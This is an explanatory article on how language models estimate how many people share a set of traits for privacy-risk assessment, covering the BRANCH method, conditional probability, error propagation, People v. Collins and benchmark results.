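# How language models go wrong when estimating what share of people have a given set of traits

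## How a language model estimates the share of people with several traits

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate how many people fit a description, such as female nurses who work nights in a particular city. Published statistics seldom cover a group that narrow, so a model has to combine several numbers: the city's adult population, the fraction of those adults who are nurses, the fraction of those nurses who are women, and the fraction of those women who work nights. Each fraction is a population share, the proportion of a stated population that has one or more traits. Multiplying the size of the population by the share who have all the traits gives the number of people who match the description.

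In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) reviewed a set of failed estimates by hand and sorted the errors into three categories: choosing which traits to count, wording a statistical question for each, and supplying the number. They were building BRANCH, a method that has a language model estimate the share of people with several traits in separate steps. They call a trait a "disclosure" because the people in their data disclose facts about themselves in writing. The older and more general term is "attribute", meaning one fact about a person, such as an age, a job or an illness.

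### Why anyone wants the count

Interest in these estimates comes from privacy research, where a small count means that someone can pick a person out. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) gave what became a standard demonstration. A Massachusetts agency had shared medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their families, believing the records were anonymous. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived, for twenty dollars and looked him up. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one lived in his postal code, so the medical record with those three values had to be Weld's. Sweeney had earlier estimated from census data that 87% of Americans were likely to be unique given their postal code, gender and date of birth.

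Sweeney's proposed remedy is k-anonymity. A released table has this property if every combination of identifying values in it, such as birth year, gender and postal code, appears in at least k rows. Each person in the table then shares those values with at least k − 1 others, so nobody can tell from the values alone which row belongs to whom.

Someone writing on an anonymous forum has no table of records in which to count matches. Zheng and colleagues redefined k as the number of people in the world who share the attributes that a text reveals. This is closer to Sweeney's "k-map", which concerns how many people a record matches once outside data are included, than to her k-anonymity. Sweeney thought that an organisation releasing data could find the k-map extremely difficult to work out directly, which is partly why she turned to k-anonymity. A language model can make a rough estimate because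 it has learned from a good deal of census and survey material.

The intended user is the person writing a post. Georgia Tech's announcement of the work, *Guess Who* (2025), describes anonymous social media users checking how likely someone is to identify them from a post. Zheng and colleagues compare the idea to a password strength meter. A user could find out, for example, how much riskier it is to give their age as 22 than as 18 to 25.

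A count of one means that an adversary who already knows a person with those attributes, such as a friend, could recognise that person as the author. A stranger on the internet could not necessarily do so, because public databases are unlikely to hold most of the attributes that people mention in posts.

### Marginal, conditional and joint shares

Three kinds of share come up in every such estimate. The marginal share P(A) is the fraction of the whole population with attribute A. The joint share P(A,B) is the fraction with both A and B. The conditional share P(B|A), read "B given A", is the fraction with B among the people who have A:

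P(B|A) = P(A,B) / P(A)

*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes conditioning on trait A as a change of base. People without A are excluded, and shares are calculated only among people with A. The direction of conditioning therefore matters. Female nurses, for example, make up a large share of nurses but a small share of women.

Rearranging the formula gives P(A,B) = P(A) P(B|A), and applying it again for each further attribute gives the chain rule. For three attributes:

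P(A,B,C) = P(A) P(B|A) P(C|A,B)

The count k is then n × P(A,B,C), where n is the size of the population.

Two attributes A and B are independent when the share of people with B is the same among people with A as in the whole population, so that P(B|A) = P(B). Multiplying their marginal shares gives the correct share with both only if they are independent. Independence can also hold within a subgroup. Suppose that men and women in nursing are equally likely to work nights. Sex and night work are then conditionally independent given nursing, so the share of nurses who work nights also applies to women nurses. The two attributes might still be correlated in the city as a whole, because more women than men are nurses.

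Shares can also be added together. Peharz gives the example of a population sorted into four age bands. The share who smoke is the sum of the share who smoke and are under 10, the share who smoke and are from 10 to 19, and so on through the bands. This works because the bands do not overlap and leave nobody out.

With many attributes, the chain rule becomes unwieldy because the last share depends on every attribute before it. A Bayesian network simplifies the calculation. In *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman (1996) defines one as a diagram of variables connected by arrows, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. The arrows into a variable come from the earlier variables it directly depends on, which Heckerman calls its parents. Where an arrow is missing, conditional independence is assumed. The joint share is the product of each attribute's share given only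 its parents.

### The steps of BRANCH

BRANCH has a language model build such a network for one text and then fill in the numbers, using a separate prompt for each decision. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the process with a post by a woman who lives in a town they call Townsbridge, works in technology, is on maternity leave and has no landlord.

The model first selects the attributes to count. It is instructed to keep those with trustworthy statistics from sources such as government or university surveys, and to leave out duplicates. It may also use facts that the text only implies. For example, a post on a forum for one city counts as a sign that the writer lives there, unless the post contradicts it, and something the writer plans to do counts as done.

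Next the model puts the attributes in order. Place of residence comes first. Broad attributes come before narrow ones, the writer's own attributes before those of partners and relatives, education before occupation, and a cause such as an illness before its symptoms.

It then decides, for each attribute in the list, which earlier ones to keep as conditions. It keeps an earlier attribute if removing it would change the share drastically. The prompt also lets the model drop an attribute if that makes the share much easier to look up, so the networks that BRANCH builds depend partly on which shares are easy to find. In the Townsbridge case, the share on maternity leave is conditioned on the town and the occupation but not on housing. Zheng and colleagues justify this by saying that housing does not affect the balance of men and women in an occupation. That may be fair for gender, but it is less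 obvious for motherhood, since parents may well own homes at a different rate from their childless colleagues.

Each share now becomes a query, a statistical question in plain language. The prompt requires the known attributes to come before the word "that" and the new one after it, as in "percentage of Townsbridge residents working in Tech THAT are mothers". This fixed order helps prevent the model from estimating the reverse, the percentage of mothers who are Townsbridge residents working in tech. The first query combines the world's population with the first attribute, and its answer is a number of people rather than a percentage, here the population of Townsbridge. If a text mentions no place, the prompt defaults to the United States or to people whose first language is English.

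Some queries are easier to answer in parts. Census tables often give ages in bands, so for a person aged 32 the model can take the share aged 30 to 34 and divide it by five, assuming the five years are about equally common. For "no landlord", it can add the share of residents who own property to the share who live with their parents. As above, adding shares works only if the groups don't overlap, since a resident who owns a flat and lives with parents would be counted twice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, split 12.5% of its queries, mostly those about age.

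The model then answers each query from memory, though Zheng and colleagues also tested versions with web search. It must give a number "no matter what", along with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

When the model has low confidence in an answer, it simplifies the query and answers again. It might replace the city with the country, drop one of the conditions or make the attribute more general. GPT-4o labelled 6.56% of its answers as wrong and simplified those queries, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, simplified 35.86% of its queries because it was uncertain.

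Finally, the answers go into one equation, and an ordinary computer program calculates the product, so the language model does no arithmetic at this stage.

### One answer instead of many steps

The usual alternative is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step within a single answer. Zheng and colleagues gave the models three worked demonstrations. In each, the reasoning selects attributes, estimates the percentage of people with each one, and puts the percentages into an equation. The model may well notice that two attributes tend to occur together, but the procedure has no separate step for deciding whether they do, or for writing out the question before answering it. When the final count is wrong, the mistake is also harder to find.

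BRANCH takes more computation because it calls a model many times for each text. Whether the separate calls are worthwhile depends partly on how much a model can do at once. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to do the BRANCH steps either as separate tasks or as a single sequence. With separate tasks, 56.52% of the model's counts fell within a factor of five of the count that human annotators had worked out, compared with 49.13% with the single sequence. The researchers attribute the gap to the complexity of the task and the shortage of training examples (216). A larger model might lose less accuracy from combining the steps.

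### Why the order of the attributes matters

The chain rule holds for any order of the attributes, so the order would not affect the count if the figures were perfect, but real figures are incomplete. Zheng and colleagues point out that the share of women among technology workers is easier to find than the share of technology workers among women, because statisticians commonly break occupations down by gender and rarely do the reverse. Putting the occupation first means the model needs the figure that is commonly published.

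The order of the variables also affects how many conditions each query includes, because each arrow in the network adds a condition to a query the model has to answer. Heckerman gives the example of a network for detecting credit-card fraud with five variables: whether a purchase is fraudulent, the cardholder's age and sex, and whether someone has recently used the card to buy petrol or jewellery. If fraud comes first, then age and sex, then the purchases, several arrows are unnecessary. Petrol purchases, for instance, depend only on fraud. If the order is reversed, with jewellery first and fraud last, every variable ends up linked to every other. Five variables have 120 possible orders, and in the worst case one would have to try them all. Heckerman advises drawing arrows from causes to their effects, which people can often do from general knowledge, and the BRANCH prompt gives the model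 a similar rule.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A city has 200,000 adults, and the description is "a woman who works there as a nurse, on nights".

| Query | Answer | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adults in the city | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Percentage of the city's adults who are nurses | 2% | 4,000 |
| Percentage of the city's nurses who are women | 88% | 3,520 |
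| Percentage of the city's women nurses who work nights | 30% | 1,056 |

The joint share is 0.02 × 0.88 × 0.30 = 0.00528, or about 0.5%, and the count is 200,000 × 0.00528 = 1,056 people. The 2% is a marginal share, while the other two percentages are conditional, each being a share of the group in the row above.

Starting with sex gives the same result. If half of the city's adults are women, the first step leaves 100,000 people, and the next query is for the percentage of the city's women who are nurses. The answer has to be 3.52%, which again leaves 3,520 women nurses and, after the last step, 1,056. But few sources would print that percentage, whereas any breakdown of the profession would include the share of nurses who are women.

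### Measuring how far off an estimate is

Scoring a model's count requires a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues had annotators produce reference answers for 220 texts: 180 Reddit posts (50 of them synthetic) and 40 conversations with chatbots. The annotators worked much as BRANCH does. They built a network for each text by hand, searched for published figures and multiplied them. To check the method, they used it on 100 groups whose size was known from census or university records, without looking at those records, and came within 22.24% of the recorded size on average.

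The reference counts range from 1 to more than 56 million, so percentage error is a poor measure of accuracy. Estimating 100 people when the true number is 2 gives an error of 4,900%, while estimating 2 when the true number is 100 gives an error of only 98%, although both estimates are off by a factor of 50. A few large overestimates can therefore dominate the average. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting had a mean percentage error of 113,157%, more than four times that of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, even though the Llama model did worse on every other measure that Zheng and colleagues used.

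They use log error instead. With E for the estimated count and R for the reference answer:

log error = |log₂ E − log₂ R|

A log error of 1 means the estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, 2 means a factor of four, and 3 means a factor of eight. Both mistakes above, estimating 100 when the true number is 2 and estimating 2 when it is 100, have a log error of 5.64. The scale is useful for measuring privacy because log₂ k is the amount of information needed to single out one person among k. For the 1,056 nurses, that is about 10 yes-or-no questions if each question halves the group. Halving the number of people reduces the number of questions by one, whether it falls from four to two or from two million to one million.

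Range accuracy is a simpler measure, the percentage of estimates that land within a set factor, a, of the reference answer:

range accuracy = 100 × (number of texts for which E/a ≤ R ≤ a × E) / (number of texts)

An estimate usually passes if it is within a factor of five of the correct number. If the correct number of nurses is 1,056, any estimate from 212 to 5,280 passes. This range is generous, and the choice of factor changes the scores considerably, as the results for o3-mini show. The last row compares two human annotators who worked separately on a tenth of the posts.

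| | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 5 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, chain-of-thought | 33.91% | 59.13% | 66.96% |
| o3-mini, BRANCH | 40.43% | 72.61% | 80.87% |
| Second annotator against first | 51.43% | 78.79% | 85.71% |

The two annotators differed by more than a factor of two on nearly half of the posts they both annotated. Another careful person could have arrived at a different reference answer, so small differences between a model's estimate and the reference mean little.

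Neither measure distinguishes an estimate that is too large from one that is too small, though the difference matters for privacy. "Too high" and "too low" always refer to the share or the count. An estimate of 6,000 night-shift nurses when the true count is 1,056 is too high, and it would leave a nurse feeling safer than she is. An estimate of 100 is too low and would make her more cautious than she needs to be. Zheng and colleagues label errors by privacy risk instead, so what their tables call an underestimate is a count that is too high.

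## How each error changes the final number

The final count is a population size multiplied by a series of shares, so an error in any of these numbers changes the count by the same proportion. If 2% of a city's adults are nurses and a model estimates 4%, the final count doubles, whatever the other shares are.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose the true count R is the population n times the shares p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₘ. A model's estimate E uses its own figures, N for the population and q₁ to qₘ for the shares. Dividing E by R and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

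log₂(E/R) = log₂(N/n) + log₂(q₁/p₁) + … + log₂(qₘ/pₘ)

Each term on the right is the signed error of one factor. It is +1 if the model's figure is twice the true one, −1 if it is half, and 0 if it is correct. The formula also covers mistakes about which attributes to count. Leaving out an attribute has the same effect as giving it a share of 100%, so its q is 1. If the model counts an attribute it should have left out, that attribute's p is 1.

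The log error that Zheng and colleagues report is the absolute value of this sum. It can be much smaller than the individual errors because positive and negative errors cancel, but errors in the same direction compound. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) studied people who split an estimate into parts and multiplied the answers. In its example, two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Ten such parts, about the most attributes in any text that Zheng and colleagues collected, would make the product more than six times the true value.

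How fast the total error grows depends on whether the separate errors are related. If each of m factors has an error with standard deviation s on the log scale, and the correlation between any two errors is c, then

standard deviation of the total = s × √(m × (1 + (m − 1) × c))

If four shares are each typically wrong by a factor of two (s = 1) and their errors are unrelated, the count is typically wrong by a factor of four. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about nine, and if they are always identical, it is 16.

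The errors may be related. MacGregor and Armstrong thought that people who lack a feel for extreme numbers guess more reasonable-looking ones, which are too low for very large quantities and too high for very small ones. If a language model did the same with rare traits, all of its small shares would be too high, and multiplying them would make the count much too high.

Errors do less harm when a model adds shares than when it multiplies them. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors, but even a single error does less harm in a sum. Suppose 60% of a town's residents own their homes and another 10% live with their parents, so 70% have no landlord. A model that doubles the 10% gets 80%, which is only 1.14 times the correct figure, whereas doubling a share in a product always doubles the count.

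Splitting an estimate into parts does not always improve it. MacGregor and Armstrong had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or in parts. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. The typical estimate of car accidents went from wrong by a factor of 93 to wrong by a factor of 1.9. But splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. Estimates of yearly immigration from Argentina went from wrong by a factor of 4.9 to wrong by a factor of 47. People disagreed as much about each part of the immigration problem as about the whole, and their errors in the parts were not independent. Separate queries should help a language model only if it can answer each one better than it can guess the count.

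### The nurse example with errors

In the invented city of 200,000 adults, 1,056 women work nights as nurses. The table shows how that count changes if a model makes one kind of mistake and gets everything else right. The last row uses the shares among all the city's adults, which are 51% for women and 5% for people who work nights.

| Mistake | Calculation | Count | Signed error | Within a factor of five? |
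|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.88 × 0.30 | 1,056 | 0 | Yes |
| Leaving out night work | 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.88 | 3,520 | +1.74 | Yes |
| Reversing the last query | 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.88 × 0.1056 | 372 | −1.51 | Yes |
| Answering 3% instead of 30% | 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.88 × 0.03 | 106 | −3.32 | No |
| Treating the attributes as independent | 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.51 × 0.05 | 102 | −3.37 | No |

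Leaving out night work is an attribute selection error, meaning a mistake about which attributes to count. It makes the count 3.3 times too high, which is 1 divided by the missing share of 30%. Omissions can only raise the count, since no share is above 100%. An estimate with an omission still passes the factor-of-five test if the missing share is at least 20% and the other numbers are right, so a model could leave out an attribute that rules out 70% of the remaining people and still be marked correct.

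Including a trait the person doesn't have lowers the estimate. If the nurse mentions collecting a child from school, and the model assumes she is a mother when the child is her niece, it will multiply by the share of mothers. If that share is 40%, the estimate falls to 422. Counting the same fact twice also lowers the estimate if the model multiplies by the same share both times. For example, a post might say both "I work nights" and "I sleep all day because of my shifts". Using the 30% for night work a second time gives 317. The second multiplier should be 100%, since all night workers work nights, and that leaves the estimate unchanged.

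A query formulation error is a mistake in wording the statistical question. It can change the number directly if the model reverses the question. For example, 30% of women nurses work nights, but the share of night workers who are women nurses is 1,056 out of 10,000, or 10.56%. Using the second figure in place of the first makes the count 2.8 times too low, even though the figure itself is correct. Reversing a query multiplies the count by the ratio of the two groups' sizes, here 3,520 women nurses to 10,000 night workers. If the groups are the same size, the mistake has no effect.

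An over-specific query has so many conditions that no published figure matches it. A correct answer to it would still give the correct count, but the model is more likely to answer it badly. The resulting error in the final number looks like a probability estimation error, which is a wrong answer to a reasonable query. Zheng and colleagues noticed that very specific queries from o3-mini often led to counts of 1, which suggests that these wrong answers tend to be too low.

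### Correct totals with wrong steps

The last two mistakes in the table give 106 and 102. One comes from a single wrong answer, the other from ignoring how the attributes are related, yet nobody could tell them apart from the count. A correct count is not much more informative. If a model leaves out night work and also believes that 0.6% of adults are nurses instead of 2%, it calculates

200,000 × 0.006 × 0.88 = 1,056

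The errors of +1.74 and −1.74 cancel, so the total is exactly right. The same model would do badly on a text where it made only one of these mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues assigned a reason to each of BRANCH's incorrect counts, so their tally leaves out any errors that cancelled in counts that passed. The percentages of wrong counts that they put down to each reason also add up to 100%, which implies one main reason per wrong count, but some wrong counts have no single main reason. For example, leaving out night work gives 3,520, which passes, and doubling the share of nurses to 4% gives 2,112, which also passes. Making both mistakes gives 7,040, which is 6.7 times too high and fails. Classifying that failure as attribute selection or probability estimation is a matter of judgement.

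### The independence ratio

An independence error is the mistake of multiplying the marginal shares of two attributes when having one changes the odds of having the other. Its size is the ratio of the true joint share to the product of the marginal shares:

independence ratio = P(A,B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = P(B|A) / P(B)

If the ratio is 1, the attributes are independent and multiplying is correct. If it is above 1, the attributes tend to occur together and the estimate is too low by that factor. If it is below 1, they tend to exclude each other and the estimate is too high.

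With more than two attributes, the ratios multiply. Women make up 88% of the nurses but 51% of all adults, a ratio of about 1.73. Among the women nurses, 30% work nights, compared with 5% of all adults, a ratio of 6. Multiplied together, these ratios make the estimate 10.4 times too low, mostly because of night work. A model that ignored only the link between nursing and sex would estimate 612, which is well within a factor of five of the true number.

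Zheng and colleagues give an example from a post whose writer is on the autism spectrum and has social anxiety. With chain-of-thought prompting, o3-mini used 10% for social anxiety, its share in the general population. Zheng and colleagues put the share among people on the spectrum at 50%. The model's figure is too low by a factor of 5, so this one mistake introduces as much error as range accuracy allows in total.

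Traits that rarely occur together are the more dangerous case for privacy, because unusual combinations make people easier to identify. Suppose a fifth of the city's adults, 40,000 people, are over 65, and only 0.5% of them work nights. The true number of night workers over 65 is 200. Multiplying the 20% of adults who are over 65 by the 5% of all adults who work nights gives an estimate of 2,000, so a 70-year-old night porter would seem ten times harder to identify than he is. Zheng and colleagues mention a 24-year-old with a hip injury, which is much less common at that age than later in life. A model that applied the hip-injury rate for all ages would overestimate the number of 24-year-olds with one.

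### Limits on a joint share

Even with no information about how two attributes are related, their marginal shares limit the joint share:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A,B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The upper limit holds because everyone with both attributes also has each one, so there cannot be more women nurses than nurses. The lower limit holds because the people with at least one attribute cannot outnumber the whole population. If 88% of nurses are women and 70% of nurses work full time, at least 58% must be women who work full time, since 88 + 70 − 100 = 58.

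Dividing the upper limit by P(A) × P(B) gives the largest factor by which assuming independence can make an estimate too low. This factor is at most 1 divided by the larger of the two marginal shares. For sex and full-time work among nurses, it is 1/0.88, or about 1.14, so the estimate can be at most 12% too low. For nursing (2%) and night work (5%), it could be as high as 20. The estimate can be more than five times too low only if both shares are below 20%, so a model should take most care over links between uncommon attributes.

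Multiplying the shares for two traits can overestimate the share of people who have both by any factor when the two shares add up to 100% or less. The true joint share could then be zero, as it is for two traits that nobody can have together, while the product of two nonzero shares is always above zero.

The limits are also an easy way to check a model's answers. If a model estimates that 30% of the city's women work nights, that means 30,600 women, but only 10,000 adults of either sex work nights, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The lower limit matters when a model adds shares instead of multiplying them, because two groups whose shares total more than 100% have to overlap. Zheng and colleagues switched off this kind of addition for the Llama models because the 70-billion-parameter version often produced parts that summed to more than 1. Passing the check is only weak evidence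 that an estimate is right. The city has 4,000 nurses, so any number of women nurses on nights from 0 to 4,000 falls within the limits, including the wrong estimate of 102.

### People v. Collins

The classic human example of an independence error is the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968), an appeal against a robbery conviction. In June 1964, someone pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with blonde hair running away, one of them remembering a ponytail, and a Black man with a beard and moustache driving a yellow car. Police arrested a married couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins. The victim could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm, so the prosecutor turned to probability. He had a mathematics instructor explain that one multiplies the probabilities of independent events, and then suggested the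 probabilities himself. Fairley and Mosteller (1974), in *A Conversation About Collins*, reproduce them, here in modern wording:

| Characteristic | Probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and said the real chance of anyone else fitting was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction, with one judge dissenting.

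The Supreme Court of California found two faults in the calculation. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six numbers, and he had not shown that the characteristics were independent, although his own witness had said that the rule required it. The judges said that most men with beards probably also have moustaches, so there was no basis for multiplying 1/4 by 1/10. If every bearded man has a moustache, the joint share is 1/10 instead of 1/40, and the independence ratio is 4, the highest that those two shares allow. The last row of the table introduces a larger error. Fairley and Mosteller note that a couple made up of a blonde woman and a Black man is almost certain to be interracial, so the 1/1,000 largely counts the same fact again. Correcting these two overlaps and keeping the other numbers changes the result from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3,000.

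Fairley and Mosteller also suggest that the prosecutor may have meant the numbers as conditional shares, starting from the bottom of the table: 1 in 1,000 couples is interracial, 1 in 10 of those includes a Black man with a beard, 1 in 3 of those includes a blonde woman, and so on. Multiplying would then be correct if the numbers were, though he had no data for them under either reading. To illustrate the rule, they use five men, three of whom are old, with one of the old men being the only plumber. Treating age and trade as independent gives 3/5 × 1/5 = 3/25 for the share who are old plumbers. Using the share of plumbers among the old men gives the correct answer, 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. Multiplying the same six fractions could therefore be a mistake or a sound method, depending on whether each is a share of all couples or only of those with the traits already counted. This is why BRANCH writes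 out a query for every share.

The Supreme Court of California also objected that, even if 1 in 12 million were right, a small share would show only that such couples are rare, not that the Collinses were the only one. In an appendix, the court calculated that if about 12 million couples could have been at the scene, and at least one matched, there was a chance of about 41% that another did too. Fairley and Mosteller criticise this figure because it depends on the number of couples, which the court admitted it did not know. With 250,000 couples, the same formula gives a chance of about 1%. A share is therefore weak evidence of identity unless the size of the population is known. Even when the expected number of matches is only 1, as it is for 12 million couples at 1 in 12 million, there is still a fair chance that somebody else matches.

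### When dropping a condition pays

Keeping every condition in every query would prevent independence errors like the one in Collins, but the queries would become very specific and the answers less reliable. Dropping a condition makes a query easier to answer, but it assumes that the condition makes no difference. If that assumption is wrong, the count will contain an independence error.

Which mistake is smaller depends on three quantities, all on the log scale. Let d be the gap that dropping the condition opens up:

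d = log₂(share without the condition / share with the condition)

Let s₁ be the typical error, as a standard deviation, in the model's answers to the full query, and s₀ the typical error in its answers to the simpler one. If neither kind of answer leans high or low, dropping the condition reduces the average squared error when

d² + s₀² < s₁²

Choosing between the simpler query and the full query involves a trade-off between bias and variance. The simpler query is wrong by a fixed amount, while the full query is right in principle but its answers vary more.

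Suppose a model is asked what share of a city's women nurses work nights, and the true share is 30%. Its answers to this query are typically off by a factor of two (s₁ = 1), and its answers to simpler queries by about 23% (s₀ = 0.3). Asking about the whole country instead of the city might change the true share to 25%, so d is −0.26. The typical error falls from 1 to 0.40, and the simpler query is clearly better. Asking about all the city's women instead of only nurses might change the true share to 5%. Then d is −2.58, and the typical error rises to 2.60. Dropping the occupation would reduce the error only if the model's answers to the full query were typically off by more than a factor of six.

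In practice, nobody knows d, because calculating it requires the specific share, which is the number that was hard to find. BRANCH relies on the model's general knowledge to judge whether a condition matters, and on the model's reported confidence as a rough guide to s₁. When the model drops a condition only to make a figure easier to look up, nothing limits d, and the condition may still matter a great deal.

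Judging each condition separately can also go wrong. Suppose a post mentions that its writer is a nurse and that she works on a hospital ward. Either fact makes night work much more likely, but the second adds little to the first. If the model checks whether it needs each fact while keeping the other, both look unnecessary. If it then drops both, its estimate returns to 5%, the share of all adults who work nights.

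Small independence errors can also accumulate across a text. For example, dropping a condition might make the share about 43% too low (d = −0.8) in each of four queries, with s₁ and s₀ as before. Dropping the condition helps in any single query, reducing the typical error from 1 to 0.85. But the four gaps have the same sign and add up to −3.2, whereas unrelated errors in the answers partly cancel. The count is typically wrong by a factor of almost ten if all four conditions are dropped, compared with a factor of four if they are all kept.

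## Experiments on choosing traits and treating them as independent

Zheng and colleagues compared BRANCH with chain-of-thought prompting on 106 texts: 66 Reddit posts and 40 chatbot conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people publish their exchanges with ChatGPT. Annotators usually worked out more than one reference answer per text, since there can be several sensible ways to order and link the attributes, so the scores are percentages of 230 reference answers. With both methods, the model received a list of the attributes annotators had marked in the text and had to decide which ones to count.

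### BRANCH against chain-of-thought

The table's first two columns of figures give the percentage of counts within a factor of five of the reference answer. The last two split the failures on all texts by whether the count was too high or too low.

| | All texts | Four or more attributes | Count too low | Count too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 55.22% | 52.34% | 12.17% | 32.61% |
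| GPT-4o, BRANCH | 66.96% | 69.53% | 20.87% | 12.17% |
| o3-mini, chain-of-thought | 59.13% | 55.47% | 16.52% | 24.35% |
| o3-mini, BRANCH | 72.61% | 74.22% | 15.22% | 12.17% |

Most of BRANCH's lead over chain-of-thought comes from texts with four or more attributes, where the gap is 17 to 19 percentage points. The percentages for those texts correspond to 128 reference answers, which leaves 102 for simpler texts. On the simpler texts, o3-mini scored about 71% with BRANCH and 64% with chain-of-thought, while GPT-4o scored about 64% and 59%, so the gap is 5 to 7 points.

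A step that checks for links between attributes has more pairs to check when the list is long, since four attributes form six pairs and two form only one. But the model can also leave out more attributes and get more shares wrong when the list is long, so the wider gap is not evidence about independence in particular.

Chain-of-thought still did better than BRANCH on some texts. The published percentages imply that o3-mini came within range of the reference answer only with BRANCH on 59 texts, and only with chain-of-thought on 28. The texts where only BRANCH succeeded had 4.44 attributes on average, compared with 3.68 for those where only chain-of-thought did.

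Each comparison uses a single model, so the difference in score comes from the procedure, not from what the model learned in training. But the procedures differ in several ways at once. BRANCH uses separate calls, written queries, a second attempt at doubtful answers, a program for the multiplication, and more computation. For o3-mini, Zheng and colleagues also changed several BRANCH prompts to correct faults they had noticed, which may account for part of the gain.

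The reference answers may also favour BRANCH, because the annotators worked in much the same way and so probably made similar decisions about what to count and what to ignore. Their accuracy on groups of known size reduces this concern, but it doesn't show how a vague remark in a Reddit post should count.

When GPT-4o uses chain-of-thought, its wrong counts are mostly too high. Multiplying the marginal shares of traits that tend to occur together makes the estimate too low, as it did in the Collins case, so that kind of independence error cannot explain most of these failures. More likely causes are omitting attributes, inflating shares, and treating traits that rarely occur together as independent.

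BRANCH greatly reduced the number of counts that were too high, but GPT-4o's counts were too low more often than before. That is probably a good trade-off for someone deciding whether to publish a post. The pattern does not hold for all models. With chain-of-thought, o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, gave counts that were too low 36.09% of the time and too high only 8.26%.

### Too many attributes or too few

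The first version of the BRANCH paper compares the attributes GPT-4o selected with those the annotators counted. GPT-4o selected 92% of the attributes the annotators counted (recall 0.920), and about 90% of the attributes it selected were ones the annotators had also counted (precision 0.901). Overall, it selected slightly more attributes than the annotators counted.

o3-mini selected nearly everything on the list, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its greater reasoning ability. They changed its prompt to emphasise attributes that a person with limited access to online databases could feasibly estimate.

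Yet when Zheng and colleagues sorted BRANCH's wrong counts by hand, they found that it had sometimes selected too few attributes. They blamed this for 20.63% of the wrong counts with o3-mini and 25.33% with GPT-4o.

Both findings can be true. Judging by its scores, GPT-4o missed 80 of every 1,000 attributes that the annotators counted and added about 101 others. The additions outnumber the omissions, but the omissions can still affect many texts. If each attribute has an 8% chance of being left out, independently of the rest, a text with four attributes has a 28% chance of losing at least one.

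Adding an extra attribute may also do less damage than omitting one. A redundant attribute doesn't change the count if the model conditions on the attribute it repeats, but omitting a rare attribute can make the count many times too high. The hand-sorted errors come only from counts that failed, so they don't include harmless additions.

A reviewer could easily put a harmful addition in another category. If the model selects a very unusual detail, it then has to write a query that no published source answers, and the reviewer may blame the query or the number instead of the selection. For o3-mini, the hand-sorted errors also come from the version whose changed prompt discouraged the model from selecting such details.

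Some omissions may result from BRANCH's instruction to keep attributes with trustworthy statistics. The annotators labelled an attribute "important" if it had no published figure but was vital to the person's privacy risk. Zheng and colleagues give the example of having two knee injuries. A model that follows the instruction closely will tend to drop such details, although they often make a person identifiable.

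Choosing attributes from a list is easier than finding them in the text. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought came within range for 56.29% of the Reddit reference answers when it had the annotators' list. Without the list, that fell to 49.67%, and its log error rose from 3.04 to 3.27. A privacy tool would have to find the attributes itself, so scores obtained with the list probably overstate performance in real use. The drop in accuracy might be larger or smaller with BRANCH.

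### Independent, dependent or case by case

BRANCH's dependence step is meant to prevent mistakes like o3-mini's with the autistic writer, when it used the general 10% for social anxiety instead of 50%. That single post does not show how common the mistake is. Zheng and colleagues tested the step more broadly by overriding GPT-4o's decisions. They treated every attribute as independent in one test and made each attribute depend on all the earlier ones in another. GPT-4o then wrote new queries and answered them, while the unaffected steps stayed the same. GPT-4o's estimates came within range 54.78% of the time with every attribute independent, 62.61% with every attribute dependent, and 66.96% when it chose case by case, as BRANCH normally requires.

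The all-independent result is almost the same as GPT-4o's 55.22% with chain-of-thought. Without its dependence step, BRANCH loses its overall advantage for this model, even though it still writes a query for each attribute and has a program do the multiplication. Comparing BRANCH with and without this step gives better evidence that dependence matters than comparing BRANCH with chain-of-thought, because far less changes between the tests.

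Treating every attribute as dependent avoids the error of wrongly assuming independence, so the drop of about four points compared with choosing case by case must have another cause. It probably comes from the more specific queries, though some of it could be random variation in the model's answers.

Assuming full dependence instead of independence raised GPT-4o's score on Reddit posts from 48.34% to 65.56%, but lowered its score on chatbot conversations from 67.09% to 56.96%. The Reddit difference amounts to 26 of 151 reference answers, while the difference for conversations is only 8 of 79 and could more easily be due to chance.

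One possible reason is that many of the Reddit posts come from forums for particular universities and towns, where attributes are closely linked. Most undergraduates, for example, are around 20. Attributes mentioned in a conversation with a chatbot may be less closely linked, in which case extra conditions would only make the queries harder.

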